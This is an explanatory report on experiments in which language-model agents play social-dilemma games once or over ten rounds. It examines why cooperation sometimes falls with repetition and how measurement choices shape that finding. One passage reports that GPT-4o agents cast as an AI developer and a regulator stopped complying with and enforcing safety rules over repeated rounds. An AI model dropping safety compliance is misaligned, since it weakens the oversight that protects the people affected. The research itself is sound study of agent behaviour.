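# Cooperation in one-shot and repeated social dilemmas among language-model agents, and why repetition can reduce it

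## One-shot and repeated games, and what theory predicts for each

In a social dilemma, every participant is tempted to act, or afraid not to act, in a way that leaves all of them worse off than if everyone had cooperated. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide, reduces these situations to small games with two players, two moves each and a number for every outcome. Researchers now give these games to language-model agents, which are large language models that receive a written prompt with the rules, the past moves and sometimes a character to play, and answer with a move.

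In a one-shot game, two players meet only once. In a repeated game, they play several rounds and see each other's earlier moves. Repetition should support cooperation, because a player who defects in one round can be punished in a later one. Yet Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) found in *When Numbers Start Talking* that pairs containing a selfish agent often cooperated less in the last of ten rounds than in a one-shot game. How surprising this is depends on which game the agents were playing and what they knew about when it would end.

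### Four payoffs, four games

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two suspects in separate cells can each stay silent, which counts as cooperating with the other suspect, or confess, which counts as defecting. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R. If both defect, each gets the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S.

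The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S, with values usually set at 5, 3, 1 and 0. Defecting earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. But if both players defect, they earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

A player who cares only about its own payoff can choose a move by comparing T with R, in case the other player cooperates, and P with S, in case the other defects. Reversing the result of one or both comparisons produces the other three games. In Snowdrift, two drivers face a blocked road, and each would rather shovel alone than stay stuck, so S exceeds P. In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch something smaller alone. R exceeds T, but S, the payoff for hunting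 the stag without a partner, is still the lowest. In Harmony, both comparisons favour cooperation.

Buscemi and colleagues used all four games, with the payoffs below. Their Prisoner's Dilemma uses penalties to minimise, shown here as negative numbers.

| Game | Order | T, R, P, S | Better move against a cooperator | Better move against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | 0, −1, −3, −5 | Defect | Defect |
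| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P | 5, 3, 0, 1 | Defect | Cooperate |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | 3, 4, 2, 0 | Cooperate | Defect |
| Harmony | R > T > S > P | 3, 5, 1, 2 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Harmony is not a social dilemma in the sense given above, although researchers often list it as one. Cooperating earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 2 rather than 1 against a defector, so defecting lowers a player's own payoff whatever the other player does. This makes Harmony useful as a control, because an agent that defects in it is not responding to the incentives of a dilemma.

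The order of payoffs in Harmony varies between studies. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) uses R > S > T > P. Cooperation dominates in both versions, but with the payoffs in the table, a lone defector scores more than its partner, 3 to 2. An agent that takes "selfish" to mean "beat the other player" would therefore have a motive to defect, even though defecting lowers its own payoff. That motive disappears when S is above T, because a lone defector then scores less than its partner.

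The Snowdrift payoffs also differ between two versions of the study by Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues. The October version has them in the correct order, but the version released in January 2026 under the same main title prints T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the January agents saw the printed payoffs, they played a second Prisoner's Dilemma under the name Snowdrift.

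### What theory predicts for a single round

The standard prediction for a game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so the predicted cooperation rate (the share of decisions in which a player cooperates) is 0. In Harmony, the only equilibrium is mutual cooperation, so the predicted rate is 1.

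Snowdrift has two equilibria in which one player shovels and the other does not. Both give a cooperation rate of 0.5, but the game does not determine which player shovels. In a third equilibrium, both players randomise. With the payoffs in the table, if the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p + (1 − p) on average and defecting earns 5p. These are equal at p = 1/3, so in this equilibrium each player cooperates a third of the time.

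In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so a player's best move depends on what it expects its partner to do. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 4p on average, while defecting earns 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Cooperating is therefore better only if p is above 2/3. Two players will cooperate if they both expect cooperation and defect if they both expect defection, but theory alone does not predict which expectations they hold.

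### Repetition with an uncertain end

In an indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each round is followed by another with probability δ, the continuation probability, which both players know. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ). Experimenters implement this by ending the game at random, a method that *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) traces to Roth and Murnighan in 1978.

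Suppose both players follow the harshest possible rule: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for good. Game theorists call it grim trigger. A player who keeps cooperating expects

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now collects T once and P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is worth keeping up if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives the condition

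δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.5, steady cooperation and defection are each worth 6 points. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. At δ = 0.25, cooperation is worth 4 and defection about 5.3, so the threat of punishment is too weak to deter defection. The sucker's payoff does not enter the formula because the player never cooperates against a defector under either plan.

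The threat is credible, too. Once one player defects permanently, the other's best reply is to defect as well, so neither has a reason to stop punishing. No punishment could be harsher, because a player can always get at least P per round by defecting. Below the threshold, therefore, no strategy can keep two self-interested players cooperating in every round.

Conditional cooperators cooperate as long as the other player does and stop when it does not. Grim trigger is an extreme case, and tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, is a milder one. Milder punishment needs a longer expected future to sustain cooperation. A player facing tit-for-tat can alternate between defecting and cooperating, and this is no better than steady cooperation only if δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), or 2/3 with the same numbers.

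Language models can produce such rules. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and defected after any other outcome, which is grim trigger. Meta's Llama 3.3 was more forgiving and cooperated in 13 of the 50 trials in which its partner had just exploited it.

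Above the threshold, cooperation can be an equilibrium, but permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium at any δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette point out that theory therefore gives no sharp prediction for patient players. In theory, then, even repetition with an uncertain horizon can increase cooperation but need not.

### Repetition with a known end

If players care only about their own points and know the number of rounds in advance (a known horizon), theory predicts no cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, just as in the one-shot game. The argument is backward induction, which solves the game from its last round to its first. In a ten-round game, nothing follows round 10, so the players face a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and both defect. Because they will defect in round 10 whatever happens in round 9, nothing they do in round 9 can be rewarded or punished later, and both defect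 then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1.

This argument is strongest for the last round, where, as Pal and colleagues note, defecting is best whatever a player believes about its opponent. The case for defecting earlier depends on those beliefs. A player who defects in round 9 because neither player will cooperate in round 10 must expect its partner to see this too, and extending the argument back to round 1 requires a long chain of such expectations. A player who thinks its partner will keep cooperating conditionally until round 8 has good reason to cooperate until about then. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that people in experiments do settle on threshold rounds of this kind.

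Theory can predict different outcomes for games of the same expected length, depending on whether the number of rounds is fixed. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared games with a fixed number of rounds H against games with a continuation probability δ, chosen so that H = 1/(1 − δ). A game of exactly four rounds then has the same expected length as one that continues with probability 0.75. With the paper's payoffs of 100, 65, 35 and 10, theory allows cooperation in the uncertain game if δ is at least 35/65, or about 0.54. Cooperation is therefore possible when δ = 0.75, but theory rules it out in the game of exactly four rounds.

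These predictions change in Stag Hunt. The induction worked because the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, so the past could not affect it, but the last round of a Stag Hunt has two. The players can cooperate in round 10 if all has gone well and defect if it has not, and either ending is an equilibrium. With the payoffs in the table, each player gets 2 points more from the cooperative ending. Mutual cooperation needs no threat of punishment in any case, because R is greater than T. A player needs only to be more than 2/3 confident that the other will cooperate, and earlier rounds provide evidence about this. A run of cooperation can raise that confidence, but a few defections by the partner can push it below 2/3. Repetition may therefore lower cooperation in Stag Hunt even if every player acts as the theory predicts.

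In Snowdrift the last round also has more than one equilibrium, so the players might take turns shoveling, or one of them might settle into never shoveling. In Harmony, backward induction applies just as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it leads to cooperation in every round. Cooperation is the best choice in round 10, therefore also in round 9, and so on back to round 1, so knowing which round is last gives no player a reason to defect.

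### How a language model plays

Buscemi and colleagues ran their games in a program that Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) built for the purpose and described in *FAIRGAME*. Before every decision, the program fills in a template and sends it to the model as a prompt. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompt names the agent and its opponent, describes the two arrests, offers two options under neutral labels, gives the number of rounds and the current round, and lists the penalties for each combination of moves. It then gives the visible history, meaning the past rounds that the agent can see, and ends with an instruction to output only a choice. The program records the move, calculates the payoffs and adds the round to the history. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes the same loop, with the full history of play in each prompt.

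The model carries nothing from one round to the next except the text in its prompt, which grows slightly longer each round and which it reads afresh for each decision. It does not learn between rounds, and a plan it had in round 3 survives to round 4 only so far as the recorded moves suggest it again. It can "remember" a betrayal only if the prompt records it. Experimenters can therefore change an agent's memory by editing the prompt. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied the visible history from 0 to 80 rounds, while Pal and colleagues, in their main experiment, showed each model only the previous round.

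An assigned personality is just one sentence near the top of the prompt, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish." A pair is called cooperative or selfish if both agents have that personality, and mixed if they have different ones. Neither agent is told which personality the other was assigned.

The adjective changes none of the payoffs, so standard theory predicts that it will have no effect unless it changes what the agent is trying to achieve. Suppose a cooperative agent counts its partner's points as equal to its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it then values mutual cooperation at 6, a lone defection by either player at 5 and mutual defection at 2. Cooperation is now better for that agent whatever the other does, so it is in effect playing Harmony.

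Prompts also differ in the information they give about when the game ends. Buscemi and colleagues told their agents that there would be ten rounds. *The Memory Curse* gave its agents the probability that another round would follow, for example 99%, which gives an expected 100 rounds. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* ran ten rounds without telling the agents the number.

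One line in the October prompt for the Prisoner's Dilemma departs from the standard repeated game, in which the payoffs of all rounds add up. The prompt states that only the penalty from the final round will apply, although earlier rounds still matter for strategy. The first nine rounds therefore carry no penalty and serve only as signals, and the theory makes no prediction about how agents will play them. Its prediction for round 10 is unchanged because agents then play the ordinary one-shot game with real penalties.

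### The puzzle

Under standard theory, repeating the Prisoner's Dilemma can raise cooperation or leave it unchanged, but should not reduce it. Repetition can raise cooperation above the one-shot level when the horizon is uncertain and the continuation probability is high enough. When the horizon is known, repetition should make no difference, because the theory predicts zero cooperation both in a single round and in the last of ten.

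Cooperation can fall with repetition only because some agents cooperate in a single round, where theory predicts that self-interested players will not. In that sense, agents that cooperate less by round 10 have moved towards the theoretical prediction, but this doesn't explain why ten rounds take them there when one round did not. Lost trust is a possible, ordinary explanation in Stag Hunt, but a fall in Harmony has no ordinary explanation because cooperating is the better move in every round, including the last.

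## The experiments that found less cooperation after ten rounds than in a single round

Buscemi and colleagues found the fall in cooperation while studying how messages between language-model agents change the way they play, and whether agents settle into signalling habits when they meet repeatedly. They ran each game both as a single round and as a series of ten. In January 2026 they published results for OpenAI's GPT-4o alone, and in October 2026 they added three models from other companies. Both times, they reported that two cooperative GPT-4o agents kept cooperating, while mixed and selfish pairs generally cooperated less in round 10 than in a one-shot game. The other models followed this pattern in some conditions and reversed it in others.

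### Design

The agents played the four games in the table above, always against another agent running on the same model. The prompt did not give the partner's personality, so an agent could learn about it only from the partner's messages and, in the repeated game, the partner's moves. In a one-shot game without messages, a cooperative agent therefore received the same prompt whichever partner it had.

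The agents played under eight message conditions. In one they exchanged no messages, and in another they wrote to each other in English. In each of the other six they saw a different kind of number sequence, produced either by the agents or by a random-number generator.

The team ran 50 one-shot games and 20 ten-round games for every combination of model, game, kind of pair and message condition. With three kinds of pair and eight message conditions, that came to 1,680 games for each model in each game, and 26,880 in all. The team kept each provider's default sampling settings, under which a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so repeated runs of the same condition can differ.

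The cooperation rates are averages over both agents and all runs. For repeated games, the team focused on round 10. A one-shot rate is based on 100 decisions, so a single decision changes it by 0.01. A final-round rate is based on only 40, so a single decision changes it by 0.025.

Averaging over both agents also hides which of them cooperated. A mixed pair scores 0.5 if the cooperative agent always cooperates and the selfish one never does, but it would score the same if both chose at random.

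None of the four models was among the strongest available in late 2026. The version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, Claude Haiku 4.5 from October 2025 and the version of Mistral Large from December 2025. The fourth model was DeepSeek-V3. Newer models would probably play differently, since these four differed considerably from one another.

### GPT-4o

Repetition did not reduce cooperation between two cooperative GPT-4o agents. They cooperated in round 10 of every run, across all four games and all eight message conditions. With English messages, their one-shot cooperation rate was already at least 0.98, so repetition could hardly increase it.

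The clearest fall came in Snowdrift, where mixed pairs that wrote to each other in English cooperated at a rate of 0.51 in a single round and 0.22 in round 10. The round-10 rate is about 9 cooperative moves out of 40, which came from at most 9 of the 20 runs. In the other runs, at least 11, both drivers stayed in their cars and each earned 0, the worst result in the game.

The rate of 0.22 is below both equilibrium rates, 0.5 and one third, so this was not a move towards what theory predicts. However, 20 runs are too few to rule out a true rate of one third. In more than half of the runs, either agent could have gained a point by shovelling alone.

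In their main discussion, Buscemi and colleagues put GPT-4o's final-round cooperation in Snowdrift at around 0.42 to 0.51 across the message conditions, while the 0.22 for mixed pairs comes from an appendix. Both could be right if the higher range averages all three kinds of pair. For example, cooperative pairs at 1, mixed pairs at 0.22 and selfish pairs at 0.1 would average 0.44. The cooperative pairs would then raise the average enough to hide how little the mixed pairs cooperated.

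In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where, according to the prompt, only the last round's penalty counted, mixed pairs without messages cooperated at a rate of 0.49 in a single round. Selfish pairs without messages had a rate of 0, and selfish agents received the same prompt in both kinds of pair, so almost all of the 49 cooperative moves must have come from the 50 cooperative agents.

By round 10, mixed pairs that saw numerical messages had a cooperation rate of 0.19. Even if the selfish agents still never cooperated, the agents instructed "You are cooperative" cooperated in at most 38% of the runs.

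Part of the drop in cooperation from 0.49 to 0.19 occurred without repetition. The two figures come from different message conditions, and when GPT-4o agents were instructed to send each other decimal numbers, mixed pairs cooperated at a rate of only 0.34 in a single round.

When GPT-4o's mixed pairs could send English messages, they cooperated slightly more in round 10 than in a single round, an exception to the pattern the team reported for the same model and game. Their rate in round 10 was 0.53, compared with 0.19 with numbers. English messages had lowered their one-shot rate below the 0.49 they reached without messages.

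In the Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish pairs had a one-shot cooperation rate of 0 without messages and 0.14 with English ones, so repetition could hardly lower it. Their rate could fall much further in Harmony, where selfish pairs writing in English cooperated at a rate of 0.97 in a single round. In the repeated game, English messages and instructed decimal numbers were associated with the largest reductions for selfish pairs, and cooperation declined towards the announced end. This decline is especially strange because the Harmony prompt explicitly states that cooperating is always better than not cooperating.

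Cooperation between mixed pairs can fall even without repetition. In one-shot Stag Hunt, their cooperation rate was 0.52 without messages and 0.35 with either English or instructed decimal numbers. After ten rounds, these pairs cooperated most in the English condition out of all eight, and English also had a higher rate than the numerical conditions in the Prisoner's Dilemma. English messages could therefore reduce cooperation in a single round but help preserve it over ten.

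### The corrected Snowdrift

The Snowdrift payoffs printed in January were those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The message data suggest that the agents really played with those payoffs and that this wasn't just a printing error. For Harmony, Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the frequencies of the most common numbers in GPT-4o's messages are the same in January and October to the last printed decimal, but for Snowdrift they differ. The most likely explanation is that the team corrected the payoffs, reran Snowdrift and kept its earlier runs of the other three games.

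The effect of messages changed along with the payoffs. In January, final-round cooperation in this game was substantially lower in some message conditions than in others, but in October it was largely similar across them. The fall from 0.51 to 0.22 was measured in the corrected game.

If the team kept its earlier runs, the October results for GPT-4o in the other three games are the January runs published again, not a replication. In that case, the new evidence in October is the results from the corrected Snowdrift game and from the three additional models.

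### The other three models

The table lists the conditions in which the one-shot and final-round rates can be compared. Where Buscemi and colleagues gave a range or a combined figure, the table shows the limit this implies.

| Model | Game | Pair | Messages | One round | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Snowdrift | Mixed | English | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | Prisoner's Dilemma | Mixed | English | below 0.49 | 0.53 |
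| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Selfish | English | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Stag Hunt | Selfish | English | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Snowdrift | Mixed | English | at least 0.27 | at most 0.17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Snowdrift | Cooperative | English | at least 0.98 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Selfish | English | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Selfish | Numbers | at least 0.54 | at least 0.88 |
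| Mistral Large | Harmony | Selfish | English | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The two largest changes in the table are increases, both from Claude Haiku 4.5. When its selfish pairs wrote in English, they almost never cooperated in a single round, but by round 10 half of their moves were cooperative in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. The increases are large partly because writing in English had made single-round cooperation so low. When the same pairs exchanged instructed decimal numbers, they cooperated at rates of 0.53 and 0.59 in a single round, roughly the level the English-writing pairs reached by round 10.

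Haiku cooperated more after ten rounds in some conditions but less in others. In Snowdrift, mixed pairs that exchanged English messages or instructed decimal numbers had a combined final-round cooperation rate of 0.08. Even if all of that cooperation came from the half that used English, the rate for those pairs cannot have exceeded 0.17, compared with at least 0.27 in a single round. The rate for two cooperative Haiku agents also fell, from at least 0.98 to 0.78, and a selfish partner cannot explain that drop.

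In round 10, Haiku cooperated more in every message condition than in the silence condition, so the researchers suggest that messages of any kind disrupt its tendency to settle into defection. This interpretation concerns the effect of messages more than the effect of repetition.

DeepSeek-V3's cooperation rose with some kinds of messages and fell with others. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish pairs cooperated surprisingly often, at an average rate of 0.74 across all conditions except English. By round 10, they averaged 0.96 with numerical messages, and no numerical condition was below 0.88. The single-round average includes pairs without messages, but even if those pairs had never cooperated, the numerical conditions could have averaged at most 0.87 in a single round, so cooperation did rise with numerical messages.

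With English messages, cooperation in DeepSeek's selfish pairs fell from 0.33 to 0.18 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and ended at 0.10 in Stag Hunt. The effect of message type was reversed for GPT-4o, whose mixed pairs kept more of their cooperation when they wrote in English than when they saw numbers. Testing only one of these models with one type of message could have led to the opposite conclusion about repetition.

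Mistral Large followed its assigned personality closely. In one-shot games, the cooperation rates of its cooperative, mixed and selfish pairs were close to 1, 0.5 and 0 in most conditions. Its selfish pairs defected even in Harmony, where defecting earned them fewer points, and cooperated at a rate of only 0.04 when they wrote in English. A cooperation rate of 0 cannot fall, so repetition could only raise it or leave it unchanged. In Snowdrift, repetition made no difference, and the selfish pairs defected in every final round. In Harmony, their cooperation rate rose to 0.30 with English messages and was 0 in every other condition.

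In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, Mistral's cooperative pairs cooperated at a rate of at least 0.85 in every condition but one, where random numbers from outside reduced the rate to about 0.6. Under repetition, they cooperated in only some conditions. With English messages, they still cooperated almost fully in round 10 in all four games.

These figures are a small and unrepresentative part of the data. Four models, four games, three kinds of pair and eight message conditions allow 384 comparisons between a single round and round 10, and most of the published numbers were included to illustrate a striking effect of messages. The general statement that GPT-4o's mixed and selfish pairs cooperated less is based on reading the plots of all the conditions together, since none of the team's 13 significance tests compares the single-round and ten-round settings. It is a fair description of GPT-4o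 but not of the other three models, and the October results show no common direction across all four.

### Earlier results from FAIRGAME

The team ran all these games in FAIRGAME, a program that can also run very different games because researchers supply the payoffs, personalities and prompt template. Its first results, from 2025, already included models that became more cooperative over ten rounds.

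In that first study, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B played the Prisoner's Dilemma in five languages, with three sets of penalties labelled conventional, harsh and mild. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 generally defected less over time. Mistral Large was stable with the conventional and harsh penalties but became markedly more cooperative with the mild ones. GPT-4o cooperated more over time with the harsh penalties but defected more with the other two.

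These trends compare early and late rounds of the same repeated game, so they do not show whether models cooperated more or less in round 10 than in a one-shot game. But a decline over ten rounds was never typical of language models as a group. In 2025, GPT-4o was the only one of the four models whose cooperation clearly declined, and only for some penalties.

The team chose GPT-4o as the reference model in 2026 because, on their reading of the 2025 results, it followed game theory most closely and gave comparatively stable answers. But in the 2025 Prisoner's Dilemma, Llama 3.1 was the most stable of the four models overall, and GPT-4o reacted most strongly to a change in penalties. GPT-4o's results may therefore depend more on the exact payoffs than another model's would.

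In the 2025 experiments, cooperative and mixed pairs received lower penalties when the prompt gave the number of rounds, which the team interpreted as more cooperation. Selfish pairs' penalties hardly changed. Backward induction predicts less cooperation when players know which round is last.

The models could also use a shared history to coordinate. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to choose the same option but disagree about which one, and all four models matched their choices more often as the rounds went on. Llama 3.1 still ended largely uncoordinated, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to matching every time. GPT-4o improved in this game, so its growing defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is unlikely to come from a simple failure to use past moves.

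Two further FAIRGAME studies tested GPT-4o over ten rounds. In one, *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) compared it with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, with and without messages between the agents. They ran each configuration ten times, both as a one-shot game and over ten rounds, and told the agents the number of rounds in only some of the games. GPT-4o gradually defected more over the ten rounds, and messages made little difference to this trend. Llama 4 Maverick tended to defect more after the first round when it could not communicate, but its behaviour was steadier when it could.

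Their main measure, the two agents' combined penalty, is an imperfect gauge of cooperation. In the harsh version, two cooperators each receive a penalty of 5, while a lone cooperator receives 10 and its partner receives none. The total is 10 in both cases, so mutual cooperation and exploitation look the same. The trends over the rounds avoid this problem because Buscemi and colleagues calculated them from the agents' moves.

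The other study, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), shows that GPT-4o's cooperation can decline even when no prompt calls an agent selfish. Three agents play a user, a developer and a regulator, with no assigned personalities in the main experiments. The user decides whether to trust an AI system, the developer whether to comply with safety rules, and the regulator whether to enforce them. The researchers expected repetition to encourage good behaviour.

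With GPT-4o, developers and regulators started out highly cooperative and became less so, while users' trust was low throughout. Complying reduces the developer's payoff by 0.5, and enforcing reduces the regulator's by either 0.5 or 5. If the user does not trust the system, neither gets anything in return. A developer or regulator whose prompt shows repeated distrust therefore has a good reason to stop complying or enforcing. Repetition may have lowered cooperation here by giving the agents accurate information about one another.

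The team suggested a broader explanation, that repetition reduces the influence of GPT-4o's training data, so its choices depend mainly on the payoffs. Its one-shot choices seemed to them to reflect both the payoffs and patterns from its training data, while its choices over ten rounds were closer to what game theory predicts for the one-shot game. This explanation would fit GPT-4o's drop in cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the payoffs favour defection, but not its drop in Harmony, where they favour cooperation.

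Mistral Large behaved differently in the same regulation game, with trust, compliance and enforcement dipping in the early rounds and then recovering. Its results over ten rounds differed most from one-shot play when users could see the regulator's reputation and make their trust depend on it. In a single round, users mostly withheld trust while developers and regulators defected. Buscemi and colleagues found that over ten rounds, the most common outcome was that the user trusted and both the developer and the regulator cooperated.

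## What comparing the final round with a one-shot decision measures

A ten-round game gives ten cooperation rates. To decide whether repetition raised or lowered cooperation, researchers must choose which of the ten to compare with the one-shot rate, or how to combine them. Buscemi and colleagues chose the rate in round 10. This choice needs a justification because they could have calculated the rate for any other round in the same way.

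### Three yardsticks

Suppose, as an invented example, that pairs of agents cooperate at a rate of 0.50 in a one-shot game, and at these rates when they play ten rounds:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Compared with the one-shot rate of 0.50, repetition raised cooperation by 0.30 in the first round (to 0.80) and by 0.10 on average (to 0.60), but lowered it by 0.20 in the final round (to 0.30). All three results are true of the same games because they measure different things.

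In round 1 the agents have no shared past, as in a one-shot game, but they have nine more rounds to play. Comparing round 1 with a one-shot game therefore shows whether the prospect of meeting again changes behaviour. One study of language models in a trust game uses this comparison.

The average shows how much the agents cooperated over the whole series. This matters most to someone affected by every round, such as a company whose software agents trade with each other all day. The average mixes the effects of past and future rounds, because most rounds have both.

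Neither round 10 nor a one-shot game is followed by another round, but agents in round 10 have already played nine rounds together. Comparing the two shows how that shared history affects their decisions.

### Why the final round is a reasonable choice

No one can punish a player for defecting in round 10 or in a one-shot game. Fear of later punishment therefore cannot support cooperation in either, so it cannot explain a difference between their cooperation rates. In round 5, by contrast, a selfish agent might cooperate only to avoid punishment in round 6.

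Agents can still take revenge in round 10 for a betrayal in round 9. The comparison should capture this, among other effects, since revenge is a response to the past. Buscemi and colleagues similarly explain that they chose the final round because history has accumulated by then and the incentives created by the approaching end are strongest.

However, besides including the history, the round-10 prompt is longer than the one-shot prompt and shows that this is the last round, so agents could be reacting to its length or to the end of the game rather than to what their partner did. Giving agents the round-10 prompt with the history removed could separate these explanations, but the team reports no such control.

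### What the final round leaves out

The final-round comparison treats a pair that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth the same as a pair that defects in all ten, because both have a final-round cooperation rate of 0. If mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points per round and mutual defection gives 1, each player in the first pair earns 28 points in total and each player in the second earns 10.

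The final round is also usually where cooperation is lowest. People who know when a game will end often stop cooperating just before it does, so experimenters who study people sometimes use last rounds as a measure. The pattern is less regular among language-model agents. GPT-4o's cooperation declined towards the end of Harmony in every message condition, but in Snowdrift it fluctuated around a middle level. A fall measured in round 10 may therefore come mostly from the last few rounds in Harmony, but this is less likely in Snowdrift.

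Buscemi and colleagues print one ten-round Snowdrift game between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent, which they describe as representative. The cooperative agent shovelled in rounds 1 to 5, 7 and 8, and the selfish agent shovelled only in round 2. The cooperation rate was 0.5 in the first round and 0 in the last, and averaged 0.40 over the game. In the first round, the cooperative agent shovelled and the selfish one waited, as in the most common one-shot exchange in the same message condition.

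The selfish agent's rewards over all ten rounds total 33 points, and the cooperative agent's total 9. In round 10 alone, each earns 0. Someone who saw only the final round would miss eight acts of cooperation and would not see that one agent had exploited the other for most of the game.

The team's published analysis of all ten rounds cannot fill this gap, because it correlates the round-by-round cooperation rates under different message conditions. A correlation shows whether two series rise and fall together, but not how high either is. For example, the average correlation between GPT-4o's games without messages and its games with English messages is 0.49. The team has promised to release the results of all 26,880 games when the paper is formally published, which would let anyone calculate first-round rates and averages.

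### A prompt in which only the last penalty counts

The October prompt for the Prisoner's Dilemma contains an unusual rule: "Only the penalty from the final round will be applied". *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) used a more conventional prompt, which told each player to maximise its total payoff over five rounds and explained that this total was the sum of the payoffs from every round.

The difference is large in theory. In an ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gains T − R at once, and can lose R − P in each later round if its partner stops cooperating. Under the final-penalty rule, both amounts are zero in the first nine rounds, so an agent gains nothing by defecting in round 3, and its partner cannot hurt it by defecting in round 4. Only the penalty in round 10 counts, and defecting is better in that round whatever has happened before.

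A self-interested agent therefore has no future gains to protect in any round. The usual argument for why repetition should help is that players cooperate now to keep a profitable relationship going. That argument does not apply to this game, so a fall in cooperation here is not evidence against it.

That leaves one real decision after nine rounds of signals that carry no penalty. These signals are also less informative than moves in an ordinary game. Cooperating with a partner who might defect normally risks a penalty of 5 instead of 3, so an agent that keeps cooperating gives some evidence of its intentions. Without that risk, an agent that plans to defect in round 10 can safely cooperate in the first nine.

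The rule strengthens the case for comparing the final round with a one-shot decision. If only the final round carries a penalty, it is also the only round with the same stakes as a one-shot game, and an average over all ten rounds would include nine decisions without those stakes. The comparison therefore suits this design, but the design is a poor model of most repeated relationships, in which every round counts.

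All this assumes that the models take the rule literally. They may instead recognise a Prisoner's Dilemma and play it as they would any other, particularly since the sentence that states the rule also stresses that the earlier rounds matter. The team did not report results without the rule, so the rule's effect is unknown.

The rule probably applied in the other three games too. Buscemi and colleagues explain that all four prompts have the same structure and differ only in the story and in whether the payoffs are penalties or rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rule is in the part of the prompt that stays the same in every message condition. But they print only that game's template in full, and give just the opening story for the others.

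If the rule did apply, it also changed those games. In an ordinary round of Stag Hunt, an agent that hunts the stag alone gets 0 instead of 2, but under this rule it could do so in the first nine rounds without losing any reward that counted. In Snowdrift, two drivers could normally share the work by taking turns. When only the last reward counts, the one who rests in round 10 gets 5 and the other gets 1, however fairly they shared the earlier rounds.

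The team's paper doesn't include a separate prompt for one-shot games. If the team used the same template with the number of rounds set to one, the rule would be true but irrelevant because the only round is also the final one, so the incentives would be those of an ordinary one-shot game.

It is also unclear whether the first FAIRGAME experiments, in 2025, used this rule. Buscemi and colleagues put the study's prompt template in an online supplement. The program calculates a payoff in every round, but it would do so whether or not the agents were told that every payoff counted. The study's OpenAI model, which the team lists as GPT-4 rather than GPT-4o, defected increasingly often with some penalties. It may have been playing an ordinary repeated game or one in which only a single round counted.

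### Could the differences be due to chance?

Each of the October study's 13 significance tests compares two message conditions, or two groups of conditions, within a single setting, so the tests do not show whether the differences between one-shot and repeated games could be due to chance. One test, for example, compares GPT-4o's mixed pairs with and without instructed decimal numbers in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

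For each test, Buscemi and colleagues shuffled the runs between the two groups 10,000 times and counted how often chance produced a difference as large as the observed one. All 13 differences remained clearly significant after correction for the number of tests. This is good evidence that messages matter, but the tests don't measure the effect of repetition.

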